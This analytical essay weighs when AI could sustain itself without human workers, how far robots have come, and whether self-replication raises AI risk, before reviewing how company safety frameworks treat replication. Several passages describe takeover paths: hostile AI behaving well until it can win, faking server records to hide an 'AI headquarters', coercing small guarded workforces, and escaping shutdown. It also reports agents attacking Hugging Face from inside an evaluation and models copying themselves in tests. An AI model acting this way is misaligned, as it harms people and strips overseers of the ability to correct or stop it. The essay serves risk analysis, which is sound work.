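No model can meet Cotra's definition through its capabilities alone. Suppose a model could operate every machine in a power station through robots, but the power company still employed people and owned no robots. If the people died, the model would have to get robots built and delivered before the grid failed. The same model might meet the definition a few years later, once companies had installed robots all the way from the mines to the data centres. Researchers would have to inspect the industry to detect this difference, because tests of the model would not show it.

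Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects companies to automate each step soon after AI systems can do it, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because it is unclear how replaceable the few remaining people are.

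Her definition requires growth as well as survival. An AI population could at first add copies by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would need more hardware, so it would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build power plants to run them. Systems that only kept existing data centres running would not qualify, although they might last for years.

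In a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages of automation based on what would happen to a sector if all its workers left. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all, "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters don't run a farm by themselves and output would fall to zero without workers. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program.

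For the production of AI, including chips, factories and power plants, adequacy is close to bare self-sufficiency. Supremacy is much harder to reach, because AI systems would have to outperform people at mining, construction and repairs as well as at design. Cotra thinks AI systems at that stage could easily take over the world if they wanted to. She expects AI research to go through the three stages first, reaching adequacy within a couple of years. Production would follow as companies put AI to work in enough places and built enough robots.

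### What would stop first

If everyone stopped work today with every data centre running normally, the grid would probably fail first, within hours or days. Automatic controls adjust power stations from second to second, but operators decide which stations run and what to do when one breaks down. In February 2021, when cold weather shut down many power plants in Texas, operators cut off millions of customers to save the grid. They later said the grid had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a total blackout. With nobody to make such decisions, one large fault could black out a region, and crews normally have to restart the grid in stages.

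Fuel would run out even if the grid stayed stable. Gas plants burn fuel as the pipeline delivers it. Coal plants often keep weeks of fuel on site, but workers have to move it. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more between refuellings, though it shuts down automatically if it loses its connection to the grid. Wind, solar and hydroelectric plants need no deliveries, but most wind and solar farms also disconnect when the grid fails.

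In a blackout, a data centre runs on batteries for minutes and then on diesel generators. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site would burn 600,000 litres of diesel a day, about 20 tanker loads. Sites commonly store enough for a day or two, so without deliveries most would shut down within a week.

A site that still had electricity could lose its cooling. Chips turn nearly all the power they use into heat, and servers shut themselves down within minutes if the coolant stops moving. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) reports that cooling the largest data centres takes millions of gallons of water a day, which a water company has to treat and pump. Sites that recirculate their coolant need less water, but their pumps and seals wear out.

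Broken chips and drives are common, but they would matter later. Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours (*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, 2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a newer Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, the 2024 rate was 3.8, so the newer job had about 40% fewer interruptions for its size. Hardware caused 78% of them, and the most common cause was the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

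Larger clusters fail more often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour. Estimates for all types of failure at that size range from one every 30 minutes (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026) to one every 18 minutes (Salpekar and colleagues' data).

These rates overstate how fragile the hardware would be if people disappeared. A conventional training job needs every GPU at once, so one fault stops the whole job. When a model only answers requests, a fault usually takes out one server or a small group, and the others keep running. Meta's software also handles most faults automatically, by restarting a server or removing it from the job. The main exceptions were numerical errors, including cases where a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting a problem. Engineers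 traced 37 of these interruptions to seven machines, and some investigations took days. AI agents could plausibly take over part of that work, since OpenAI's agents already succeed at most tasks that involve monitoring training runs.

Software can remove a broken server from a job, but the server stays broken. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many faults that only the supplier could repair. Suppose 2–5% of the remaining servers failed every month and nobody repaired them.

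| Time without repairs | Servers left at 2% a month | Servers left at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78% | 54% |
| 3 years | 48% | 16% |
| 5 years | 30% | 5% |

A restart would revive some of these servers, but old machines fail more often, and one broken switch can cut off many working ones. Even so, hardware failures would take years to stop an AI system that had secure power and cooling. A site that began with 12,500 servers and lost 5% of the remaining ones each month would still have one left after 15 years. A few copies could therefore survive on a shrinking stock of old machines, but they would not be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

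Spare parts would extend that time if something could install them. The memory that fails most often is in the same package as the GPU, so replacing it usually means replacing the whole GPU. Once the spares ran out, the AI population would need chip factories.

Those factories would be among the first things to stop, since even a brief power cut can ruin the wafers in production. AI systems already running could do without the factories for years, but restarting production would be extremely difficult. *The Machine Behind AI*, an analysis of the supply chain, finds that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory and that all three depend on TSMC to package it. It also finds that two German companies, Carl Zeiss SMT and Trumpf, are the only makers of certain components in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Globaia maps about 400 sites in the AI supply chain, including mines,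 plants and factories. According to the IMF, China refines 80–90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths.

Growth would take still more labour. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that a new data centre takes about 5 person-years of work per megawatt, and the power generation for it another 6. One gigawatt would therefore take about 11,000 person-years, not counting the work of making the chips.

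### Robots in late 2026

Without people, robots would have to do all of this work. Meta has been testing two-armed robots on network cables at its data centre in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes them as slower than human technicians and still supervised. Meta is also testing robots that restart servers or reseat components. Its inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their cameras can't distinguish a green indicator light from a red one. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems.

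One Meta worker thought that a successful cable-swapping robot could eliminate up to 80% of the work in some roles, but Helen Oleynikova, the head of Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution." Microsoft researchers have made more progress on one repair in experiments. Their robot moves cables aside with one arm and uses the other to insert a transceiver, the part that connects a cable to a machine.

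Robots for the power grid are still mostly at the planning stage. In April, the Chinese utility State Grid announced it would spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to maintain the grid and inspect substations, according to *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation published by SigmaLive.

Humanoid robots have longer records in warehouses and factories. Shimel's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026) reports that Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 crates at a GXO warehouse, and that a Figure 02 worked 1,250 hours over about ten months at a BMW plant. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), the BMW robot worked ten-hour shifts and moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or about 72 an hour. But 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts, so the robot probably worked on little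 more than half of the plant's working days.

Robots do best at a single repeated step. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot from the company Aitu that separates pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, for one type of product and one fabric. Aitu's general manager said humanoids were "still unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement." Robots are less reliable in unfamiliar places. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 homes that were new to them.

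Humanoids are also slow. At a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, a staff member told Reuters that the robots did simple tasks at 20% of a person's speed. The manufacturer UBTech rates its latest humanoid as at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*.

A robot that worked at 20% of human speed and never stopped would do 88% as much in a year as a full-time employee, who works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. A robot's need for a person to free it whenever it gets stuck is a more serious limitation than low speed, because a self-sufficient AI population would have nobody to send. Shimel concludes that the industry is "scaling bodies faster than it is proving autonomous labor".

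### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disagree about how soon AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

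They disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their "brains", which are improving for the same reasons chatbots improved, including larger models and more data. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. He notes that human hands have many touch sensors and control force precisely, and that a human body can work for decades, while a robot may need repairs after days.

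The evidence from 2026 mostly favours Cotra on this point. Figure's model succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour, so better training made a large difference. Executives and researchers told Reuters that Chinese humanoids had excellent hardware but lacked the intelligence for general work. Hands are still a problem, though. The company Galbot says its pharmacy robots succeed more than 95% of the time, and that most failures come from difficulty grasping an item. A shortage of training data could also slow progress in the robots' intelligence. An analyst citing industry estimates told Reuters that the industry has about 500,000 hours of good data and needs 100 million.

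Lee's second argument is that physical technology takes longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well but still aren't everywhere. Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that the profits from delivery robots were uncertain, while the incentive to automate chip factories is much stronger. Cotra agreed, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee wasn't sure that a shortage of workers was what limited the factories.

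Lee's examples are also a weaker guide if AI systems take over much of the engineering, as Cotra expects, because human engineers did most of the work at Waymo and Starship. But AI can speed up the design of a robot's elbow more easily than it can build a factory or find out whether the elbow lasts ten years.

The number of robots also matters. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots, while Cotra speaks of millions of robot bodies. Manufacturers will probably ship around 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Reuters cites a BofA forecast of 1.2 million a year by 2030. Gunn (2026), in *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*, reports a forecast that American production will grow by about 34% a year after 2030, to 1.5 million by 2035. The table shows when the number of working robots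 worldwide would pass three totals at such growth rates.

| Assumption | 5 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output doubles every year from 2026, and no robot wears out | 2032 | 2036 | 2040 |
| Output doubles every year from 2026, but each robot lasts only a week | 2039 | 2043 | 2046 |
| Output is 1.2 million in 2030 and then grows 34% a year, and no robot wears out | 2032 | 2041 | 2049 |

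If a few million robots are enough, manufacturing would not rule out Cotra's date. If it takes 100 million, output would have to double every year for a decade and reach 51 million robots in 2036, more than half the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year. Accounting for Lee's point about repairs, as the second row does, delays each total by six or seven years, though this exaggerates the effect because owners would repair most broken robots.

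Lee also expects companies to prefer specialised machines to humanoids. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable, and can do 95–99% of a job if a person does the rest, such as bringing it a box of parts. Such automation would raise production enormously, but would still need people. Most industrial robots in China are already fixed, single-purpose machines, and humanoids make up a tiny share, according to MERICS.

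Some of the necessary knowledge may not be written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings prevent specific faults on specific machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that future systems will learn quickly by trial and error. The profit argument works for chip factories but is weaker for obscure suppliers of valves or chemicals, where there is less money in automating the work. For those, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can learn unfamiliar jobs.

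She also describes a route that does not depend on humanoids. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had designed small, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades. This route is much harder to test than the rest of her case because there is no early version whose progress anyone could measure.

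Lee and Cotra would both watch the number of humanoid robots. Lee said that rapid growth in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids, even ones with poor hands, would be a sign that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would move her forecast for the robot route to a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if automation did not take over more of the steps in making AI. She also wants measurements of how fast robotic hands are improving.

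Shipments have since grown quickly. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, and HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* gives a total above 38,000 by the end of September. But growth in the third quarter came mainly from places such as theme parks and shops. Sellers's *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) reports that Chinese governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of the year, and that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. These shipments are therefore only weak evidence for Cotra's date. The number of robots doing paid work without a supervisor would be a better measure.

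Ten years looks optimistic, because cheap robot bodies, dependable skills and mass production would all have to be achieved at almost the same time. Lee's estimate of a less than 10% chance within 20 years seems too low, because one change in training greatly improved Figure's robots and AI may soon do much of the engineering.

### How few people would be enough

AI systems could become much less dependent on people long before they were self-sufficient. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled workers, each wearing a head camera and an earpiece through which the AI gave instructions. Lee agreed that AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra thought thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work.

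Lee argues that even if a robot does 99% of each job, the remaining 1% is spread over too many places for one small group of people to do it all. A mine in Chile needs somebody on site, and someone else has to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables.

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. If the number is 30 million and the amount of work stays the same, automating 99% of it would leave 300,000 people. Getting down to 1,000 would require automating 99.997%. Waymo had the same difficulty, because the last fraction of a percent contains the rare and awkward cases. Cotra would like researchers to map every step of AI production and track how many people it needs over time.

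The workers' level of expertise matters as much as their number. An expert whose skill the AI lacks can refuse to work, or damage a machine in a way the AI doesn't notice. A worker who only follows instructions from an earpiece is easier to check and replace. Some technicians already think their employers are moving in this direction. Sheera (2026), in *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*, quotes one complaint: "They no longer want people who can think independently." But AI is not yet a dependable manager, as Luna showed when it forgot the lateness policy at Andon Labs' shop.

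While the economy functions, many people would do this work for ordinary wages without knowing that the customer was an AI system. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she expects AI systems to be better than any expert at computer work in the early 2030s, and that such systems could use human labour to build robots for themselves. Those robots might run the chip factories and gather the raw materials within perhaps a year or two. The AI systems would need people's cooperation only until then, and people might give it willingly because the work would look like any other industrial boom.

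An AI system would find it harder to coerce a large workforce than a small one. Cotra points out that once an AI population needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. A thousand people could live at one guarded site under constant camera surveillance. Controlling tens of millions of people spread over every continent would take something like the police force of a large state, because they could strike, hide or sabotage equipment. The AI system would also have to keep them alive, so it would depend on farms, water supplies and hospitals.

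## Do these capacities change how large the risk from AI is?

An AI system that depended on farms, hospitals and chip factories could still do enormous harm before it ran out of what they provide. Abilities that come long before self-sufficiency, such as paying rent or spreading to new machines, might therefore make AI more dangerous, but researchers disagree about how much. Some think an AI system that people can't remove crosses a threshold, because mistakes then become permanent. Others see replication mainly as a measure of skill. Some expect people to keep dangerous systems running, so the systems would never need to sustain themselves. More optimistic researchers expect people to stay in charge because AI depends on them.

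People who estimate the risk from AI don't all mean the same thing by "risk". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that people in the industry often state a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some of them mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Axios adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

### Mistakes that people can't undo

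People make most technologies safe by trial and error. When an aircraft turns out to have a fault, airlines ground it until engineers fix it. This works only if somebody can withdraw the product. Nobody could withdraw an AI system that copied itself to new machines faster than people removed it, so a developer's mistake would persist. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon make a similar argument in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), a LessWrong post that treats ARA as a possible point of no return.

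The argument doesn't have to assume that the first lasting replicator is very dangerous. Suppose that it has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, perhaps because a criminal redirects it or because it gets into something important. The chance that it causes one within *n* years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% over ten years and almost 40% over 50. If people could remove the same system within a month, the chance would be about 0.08%. The yearly chance could also rise. A replicator wouldn't need any skill at AI research to improve, because it could download each new open-weight model and run that instead.

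A program can last for years without remaining a threat. Conficker was mostly a nuisance after its operators lost control of it. An AI worm that carried its own model would be worse, but even a very large network of television boxes would have little computing power. Defenders will have better models too, so the yearly chance of a catastrophe might fall rather than rise. At 0.01% per year, a permanent replicator would have only a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in 50 years. The argument that a replicator could be permanent is strong, but how much permanence matters depends on that yearly chance, which nobody has measured.

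A single threshold is harder to apply to open-weight models, because publishing the weights is already irreversible, whether or not the model can copy itself. Replication adds to the risk only if the system then keeps running when no person wants it to.

Irreversibility changes which safeguards are useful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July, makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from Anthropic's internal use of AI, and concludes that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from both. The safeguards it describes include monitoring after the fact and measures that block an action, such as security for the model weights. A monitor that detects an agent's action the next day is still useful if the agent weakened a piece of code, because staff can restore the code, but it is too late if the agent sent the weights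 to a stranger's server.

### Replication as a yardstick

One reply in the long debate started by Segerie and Gédéon's post was that an AI system able to survive on its own would already be able to do serious harm where its developer had put it. To replicate in the wild, an agent has to break into computers or deceive people, get money and carry out long plans while others try to stop it. An agent with those skills could use them with far better resources inside an AI company. It might have access to the company's code and thousands of GPUs, and the company would pay for the electricity, whereas outside the agent would have to pay for its own servers.

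On this view, tests of replication measure how capable a model is, but escape itself adds little to the danger. Some participants in the debate thought human-level rogue agents would be hard to eliminate completely, because it was easy to buy or rent GPUs without much checking. But they didn't expect such agents to obtain as many GPUs as a well-funded company, or to threaten a takeover without much greater abilities.

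The incidents of 2026 fit this view fairly well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage from inside OpenAI's evaluation, without copying their weights. METR's priorities have also moved in this direction. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined rogue deployments inside AI companies, not replication in the wild.

However, whether a model has replicated is a poor measure of the risk it poses. Qwen3.6-27B has copied itself in tests, but a model of that size is much weaker than the best models and probably couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra is far better at hacking but can't easily get hold of its own weights. A regulator who ranked models' risk by whether they had replicated would put Qwen3.6-27B above GPT-6.2 Astra.

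The claim that escape adds little is also more convincing for models whose weights companies keep private. An agent that escapes from a company gives up the company's resources, although it gains a lot of freedom because the company could have switched it off. An open-weight model on a private user's computer has no comparable resources to give up, and the ability to find its own hardware and money could let it keep running after its user loses interest.

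### When people keep harmful systems running

Worms and rogue agents may be a distraction if people are going to build and maintain the dangerous systems anyway. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) asks how AI systems with roughly human abilities could become numerous enough to defeat humanity. He assumes that in about 2036 a company trains a system that can do anything a person can do remotely. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

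Those copies would not have to spread by themselves. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable, and then to give them jobs throughout the economy, possibly including operating robots and weapons. If the systems were hostile, they could behave well until they had a good chance of winning. Karnofsky considers only whether hostile systems could succeed, not why they would be hostile.

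The ability to survive shutdown still matters in this scenario, though at a later stage. If it became obvious that the AI systems were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or switch off the places where most of the servers were. Karnofsky therefore thinks the systems would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories safely. They might use persuasion or threats to get people to rent it for them, or fake their records so that a company believed its servers were doing ordinary work. Karnofsky supports the view that people will create large numbers of AI systems themselves, but he thinks self-copying would matter more if they created only a few, because a system that began to copy itself would then have little competition for server space.

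Other researchers describe catastrophes in which AI systems never fight anyone. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. Each of these harms could come from a system that a company or government deliberately runs and could switch off at any time.

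*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains why people might not switch such systems off. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions can neglect people with fewer consequences for themselves. A company that kept human managers as a precaution would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that depended on taxes from automated companies would have more reason to please those companies than its voters. Each loss of influence would make the next harder to resist. Eventually, people could still own the off switches but have no practical way to get anyone to use them.

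History gives some support to the idea that people keep harmful technology running. Companies sold leaded petrol for cars from the 1920s, despite early warnings from doctors, and Algeria, the last country to stop, did so in 2021. Leaded petrol had no capacity to keep itself in use, but it stayed on sale because it was useful and profitable and its harm was spread thinly over many people. However, countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases that destroy the ozone layer, only 13 years after chemists identified the danger. That agreement was easier to reach because there were cheap substitutes and only a few large producers.

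The response to AI has also been quick when the harm was visible and had an obvious source. California banned Waymo's cars from freeways six days after the first of them drove into the construction zone. OpenAI shut down its training-environment service in July, even though this interrupted its own research. Neither case shows how people would respond to the harms that Kasirzadeh or Kulveit and colleagues describe, which would build up slowly and have many causes.

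Competition is a better test. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms of Anthropic, which includes the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to Calvin, the new version drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to other safety decisions that had cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons. He also argued that a company at the frontier has much more influence on the industry's standards. That may be true, but every leading company can make the same argument for not stopping first.

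*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a scenario in which people lose influence as the economy comes to need them less. No single AI system has to be self-sustaining for this to happen, but the same process would eventually produce a self-sufficient AI population. The scenario differs from the worry about self-sufficiency mainly in that people lose influence years before the last human worker becomes unnecessary.

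### Leverage from dependence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a much more hopeful conclusion from the way AI fits into the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread because companies, laws and habits had to change first. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A clever model cannot control a factory until someone connects it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do so only after the model has proved reliable in less important work. Ordinary controls such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and restricted permissions would also limit the damage from a badly behaved system, and they don't depend on the model having good values.

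Dependence on people strengthens this case. As long as AI systems need electricity, repairs, accounts and legal permission, people can refuse to provide them, and can do so again after each new problem. California withheld permission in this way when it banned Waymo's freeway rides. An AI system that gained a foothold somewhere would still have to buy or steal what it needed from an economy run by people.

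This leverage has limits even now. Power companies could stop a worm on the world's television boxes by cutting off power to millions of homes, but they wouldn't. To use the leverage well, people need to know which machines the system is on, agree to act and have a way to stop it without stopping much else. They might meet none of these conditions for a worm on household devices, even if it depended completely on human labour. For a profitable system in a large company's data centre, the main obstacle would be getting people to agree to act.

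People have also given AI agents more access than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies. Owners connected OpenClaw to their email and files within months of its release, often without turning on the available protections. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that their prediction concerns safety-critical work, where mistakes do more damage and regulators are stricter, so the use of personal agents is weak evidence of how a power company will behave.

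The leverage humans have because AI depends on them may also run out. It will probably last less than ten years if Cotra is right about when AI will become self-sufficient, and decades if Lee is right. Humans' own dependence on AI also weakens this leverage. A hospital that relies on AI to schedule its operations can't switch the AI off without harming patients, so the threat to do so becomes less credible as the AI becomes more useful.

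### Why extinction differs from other catastrophes

The need for human maintainers matters most when the harm is extinction. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, examines what it would take for AI to kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate.

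In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist who studied whether AI could cause human extinction calls nuclear war and pandemics more tangible concerns than AI doom. The RAND researchers found that extinction would be very difficult to cause, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. They thought that even a war with every existing nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000 people out of 8 billion. But the researchers could not rule extinction out, and considered it possible that an AI system could make the planet uninhabitable by having enough powerful greenhouse gas manufactured.

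The study concludes that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to get people's help and hide its plans from them, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. The Sociable, a technology news site, illustrates the last requirement with a pandemic, in which the AI's maintainers would themselves be dying as the disease spread and the AI would have to continue without them to reach the survivors.

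A catastrophe that killed millions of people would require much less, as this comparison suggests.

| What RAND lists for extinction | Would a catastrophe that killed millions need it? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No. The deaths could be a side effect of a task, or a person could have ordered the attack |
| Control over the necessary physical systems | Some control, for example over a region's electricity in winter |
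| Help from people, and concealment | Possibly, but for days or weeks instead of years |
| Survival without human maintainers | No. The system could stop working soon after the harm was done |

Self-sufficiency is almost irrelevant to the risk of catastrophes short of extinction. An AI system that destroyed the power grid it ran on would also shut itself down, as Cotra's milestone implies, but people would still die in the blackout. The risk of such catastrophes depends on the system's access to dangerous equipment and how long it can act before somebody stops it.

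Survival without maintainers may not be necessary even for extinction. The RAND researchers include it because they expect that an AI system would have to kill the remaining people after society collapses. A method that continued by itself would remove that need. Some industrial greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years, so the factories could stop once they had released enough. An AI system that used such a method without being able to survive alone would have to be indifferent to its own end. That is conceivable, given that some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack gave up their runs to help the group, but it rules out the usual motive for a takeover, which is to keep pursuing a goal afterwards.

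If an AI system aims to outlast people, deliberately causing human extinction would make sense only once it can sustain itself without them. This offers some reassurance about the next few years, but not about an AI system that miscalculates, or one that takes control and keeps a human workforce alive to maintain it.

### A worked example

Much of the disagreement comes down to how the total risk divides between catastrophes that require an AI system to persist outside human control and those that don't. Let *P* be the chance that some AI system comes to persist in this way, *C* the chance that it then causes a catastrophe by doing so, and *N* the chance of a catastrophe that needs no such persistence. If we count each catastrophe under only one heading, the total risk is

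*R* = *P* × *C* + *N*

The numbers in the table are invented. Both columns start with the same total risk, 4%, and the same chance of persistence, 10%.

| | Most of the risk needs persistence | Little of the risk needs persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of persistence (*P*) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that persistence leads to catastrophe (*C*) | 30% | 4% |
| Risk from paths that need persistence (*P* × *C*) | 3% | 0.4% |
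| Risk from other paths (*N*) | 1% | 3.6% |
| Total risk | 4% | 4% |
| Total risk if *P* doubles to 20% | 7% | 4.4% |

Doubling the chance of persistence raises the total by three quarters in one case and by a tenth in the other. In general, doubling it raises the total by the share that originally depended on persistence. Segerie and Gédéon's argument suggests something like the left-hand column, and Kasirzadeh's suggests the right. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could accept either division but object that all the numbers are too high.

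The replication experiments mostly provide evidence about *P*, and much less about *C* and *N*. Two people with these opposite views could agree completely on *P*. This may be why each new demonstration alarms some readers and leaves others unmoved.

Two adjustments make the example more realistic, one by lowering the estimated risk and the other by raising it. If *P* doubled because small models became able to persist on television boxes, the additional systems would be weaker than those people had worried about before. Suppose such a system had only a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the left-hand column, the paths that need persistence would then contribute 10% × 30% + 10% × 3% = 3.3%, and the total would rise from 4% to 4.3%, not to 7%.

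But *P* might instead double because the best models had become much better at hacking and long-term planning. Those skills would also help a criminal, or an agent inside a company, so *C* and *N* would rise too and the total could more than double. This case illustrates the yardstick view, because the replication itself would cause only part of the increase and the improvement that made it possible would cause the rest.

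Nearly all the extinction risk from AI systems that want to outlast people would depend on those systems being able to persist. This would be much harder than persisting on infected household devices, because the systems would have to run power stations and chip factories. A worm that doubled the chance of lasting infections in household devices would hardly affect this risk.

### How companies classify replication

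The three leading American developers all began by treating replication as a major warning sign, and all three later gave it a smaller role.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, had a category for model autonomy. A model that could survive and replicate in the wild, at a profit and with minimal instruction, would have reached its highest level, "critical". The April 2025 version dropped that category. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and makes autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) a "research category", which OpenAI studies but which doesn't by itself trigger its strictest safeguards. To be tracked, a capability has to create a plausible, measurable and new risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm has to be sudden or impossible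 to remedy.

OpenAI's definition of the ARA category is close to the yardstick view. It covers a model that could survive, replicate, resist shutdown and commit crimes that add up to severe harm without using the capabilities OpenAI already tracks. A replicator that did its damage by hacking would therefore come under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it could miss harm that a replicator causes by acting many times, because the tracked categories measure what a model can do on one occasion.

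Anthropic made similar changes. Its original policy, from September 2023, listed early signs of autonomous replication as one of the things that would put a model at its third safety level. In October 2024 it replaced that threshold with a checkpoint, which leads to further tests and preparation but doesn't automatically require stricter safeguards. The August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons, but doesn't treat replication as a separate threat model. Anthropic's earlier reports on sabotage treated a model's escape as one of several paths to catastrophe, along with deliberately poor work on safety research.

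Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, contained the clearest definition of the three. It set a "critical capability level" for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version drops that level and puts more weight on models that could automate AI research, and on models that could reason well enough about their situation to undermine human control without being noticed.

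| Framework | Early treatment of replication | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A sign of the highest level of risk (2023) | A research category (2025) |
| Anthropic | Part of a safety-level threshold (2023) | A checkpoint for more tests (2024), then no separate threat model (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level (2024) | No level of its own (2025) |

These changes came before most of the strong evidence. Palisade's chain across four countries, the adaptive worm and the television-box experiments all date from 2026. By OpenAI's own criteria, replication now looks more plausible and easier to measure than it did in April 2025. It does not yet meet the severity criterion, because nobody has shown that a replicator could kill thousands of people without also having a capability that OpenAI already tracks. The companies' decision was defensible when they made it and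 may still be right, but they should check it against the new results.

### European and Chinese rules

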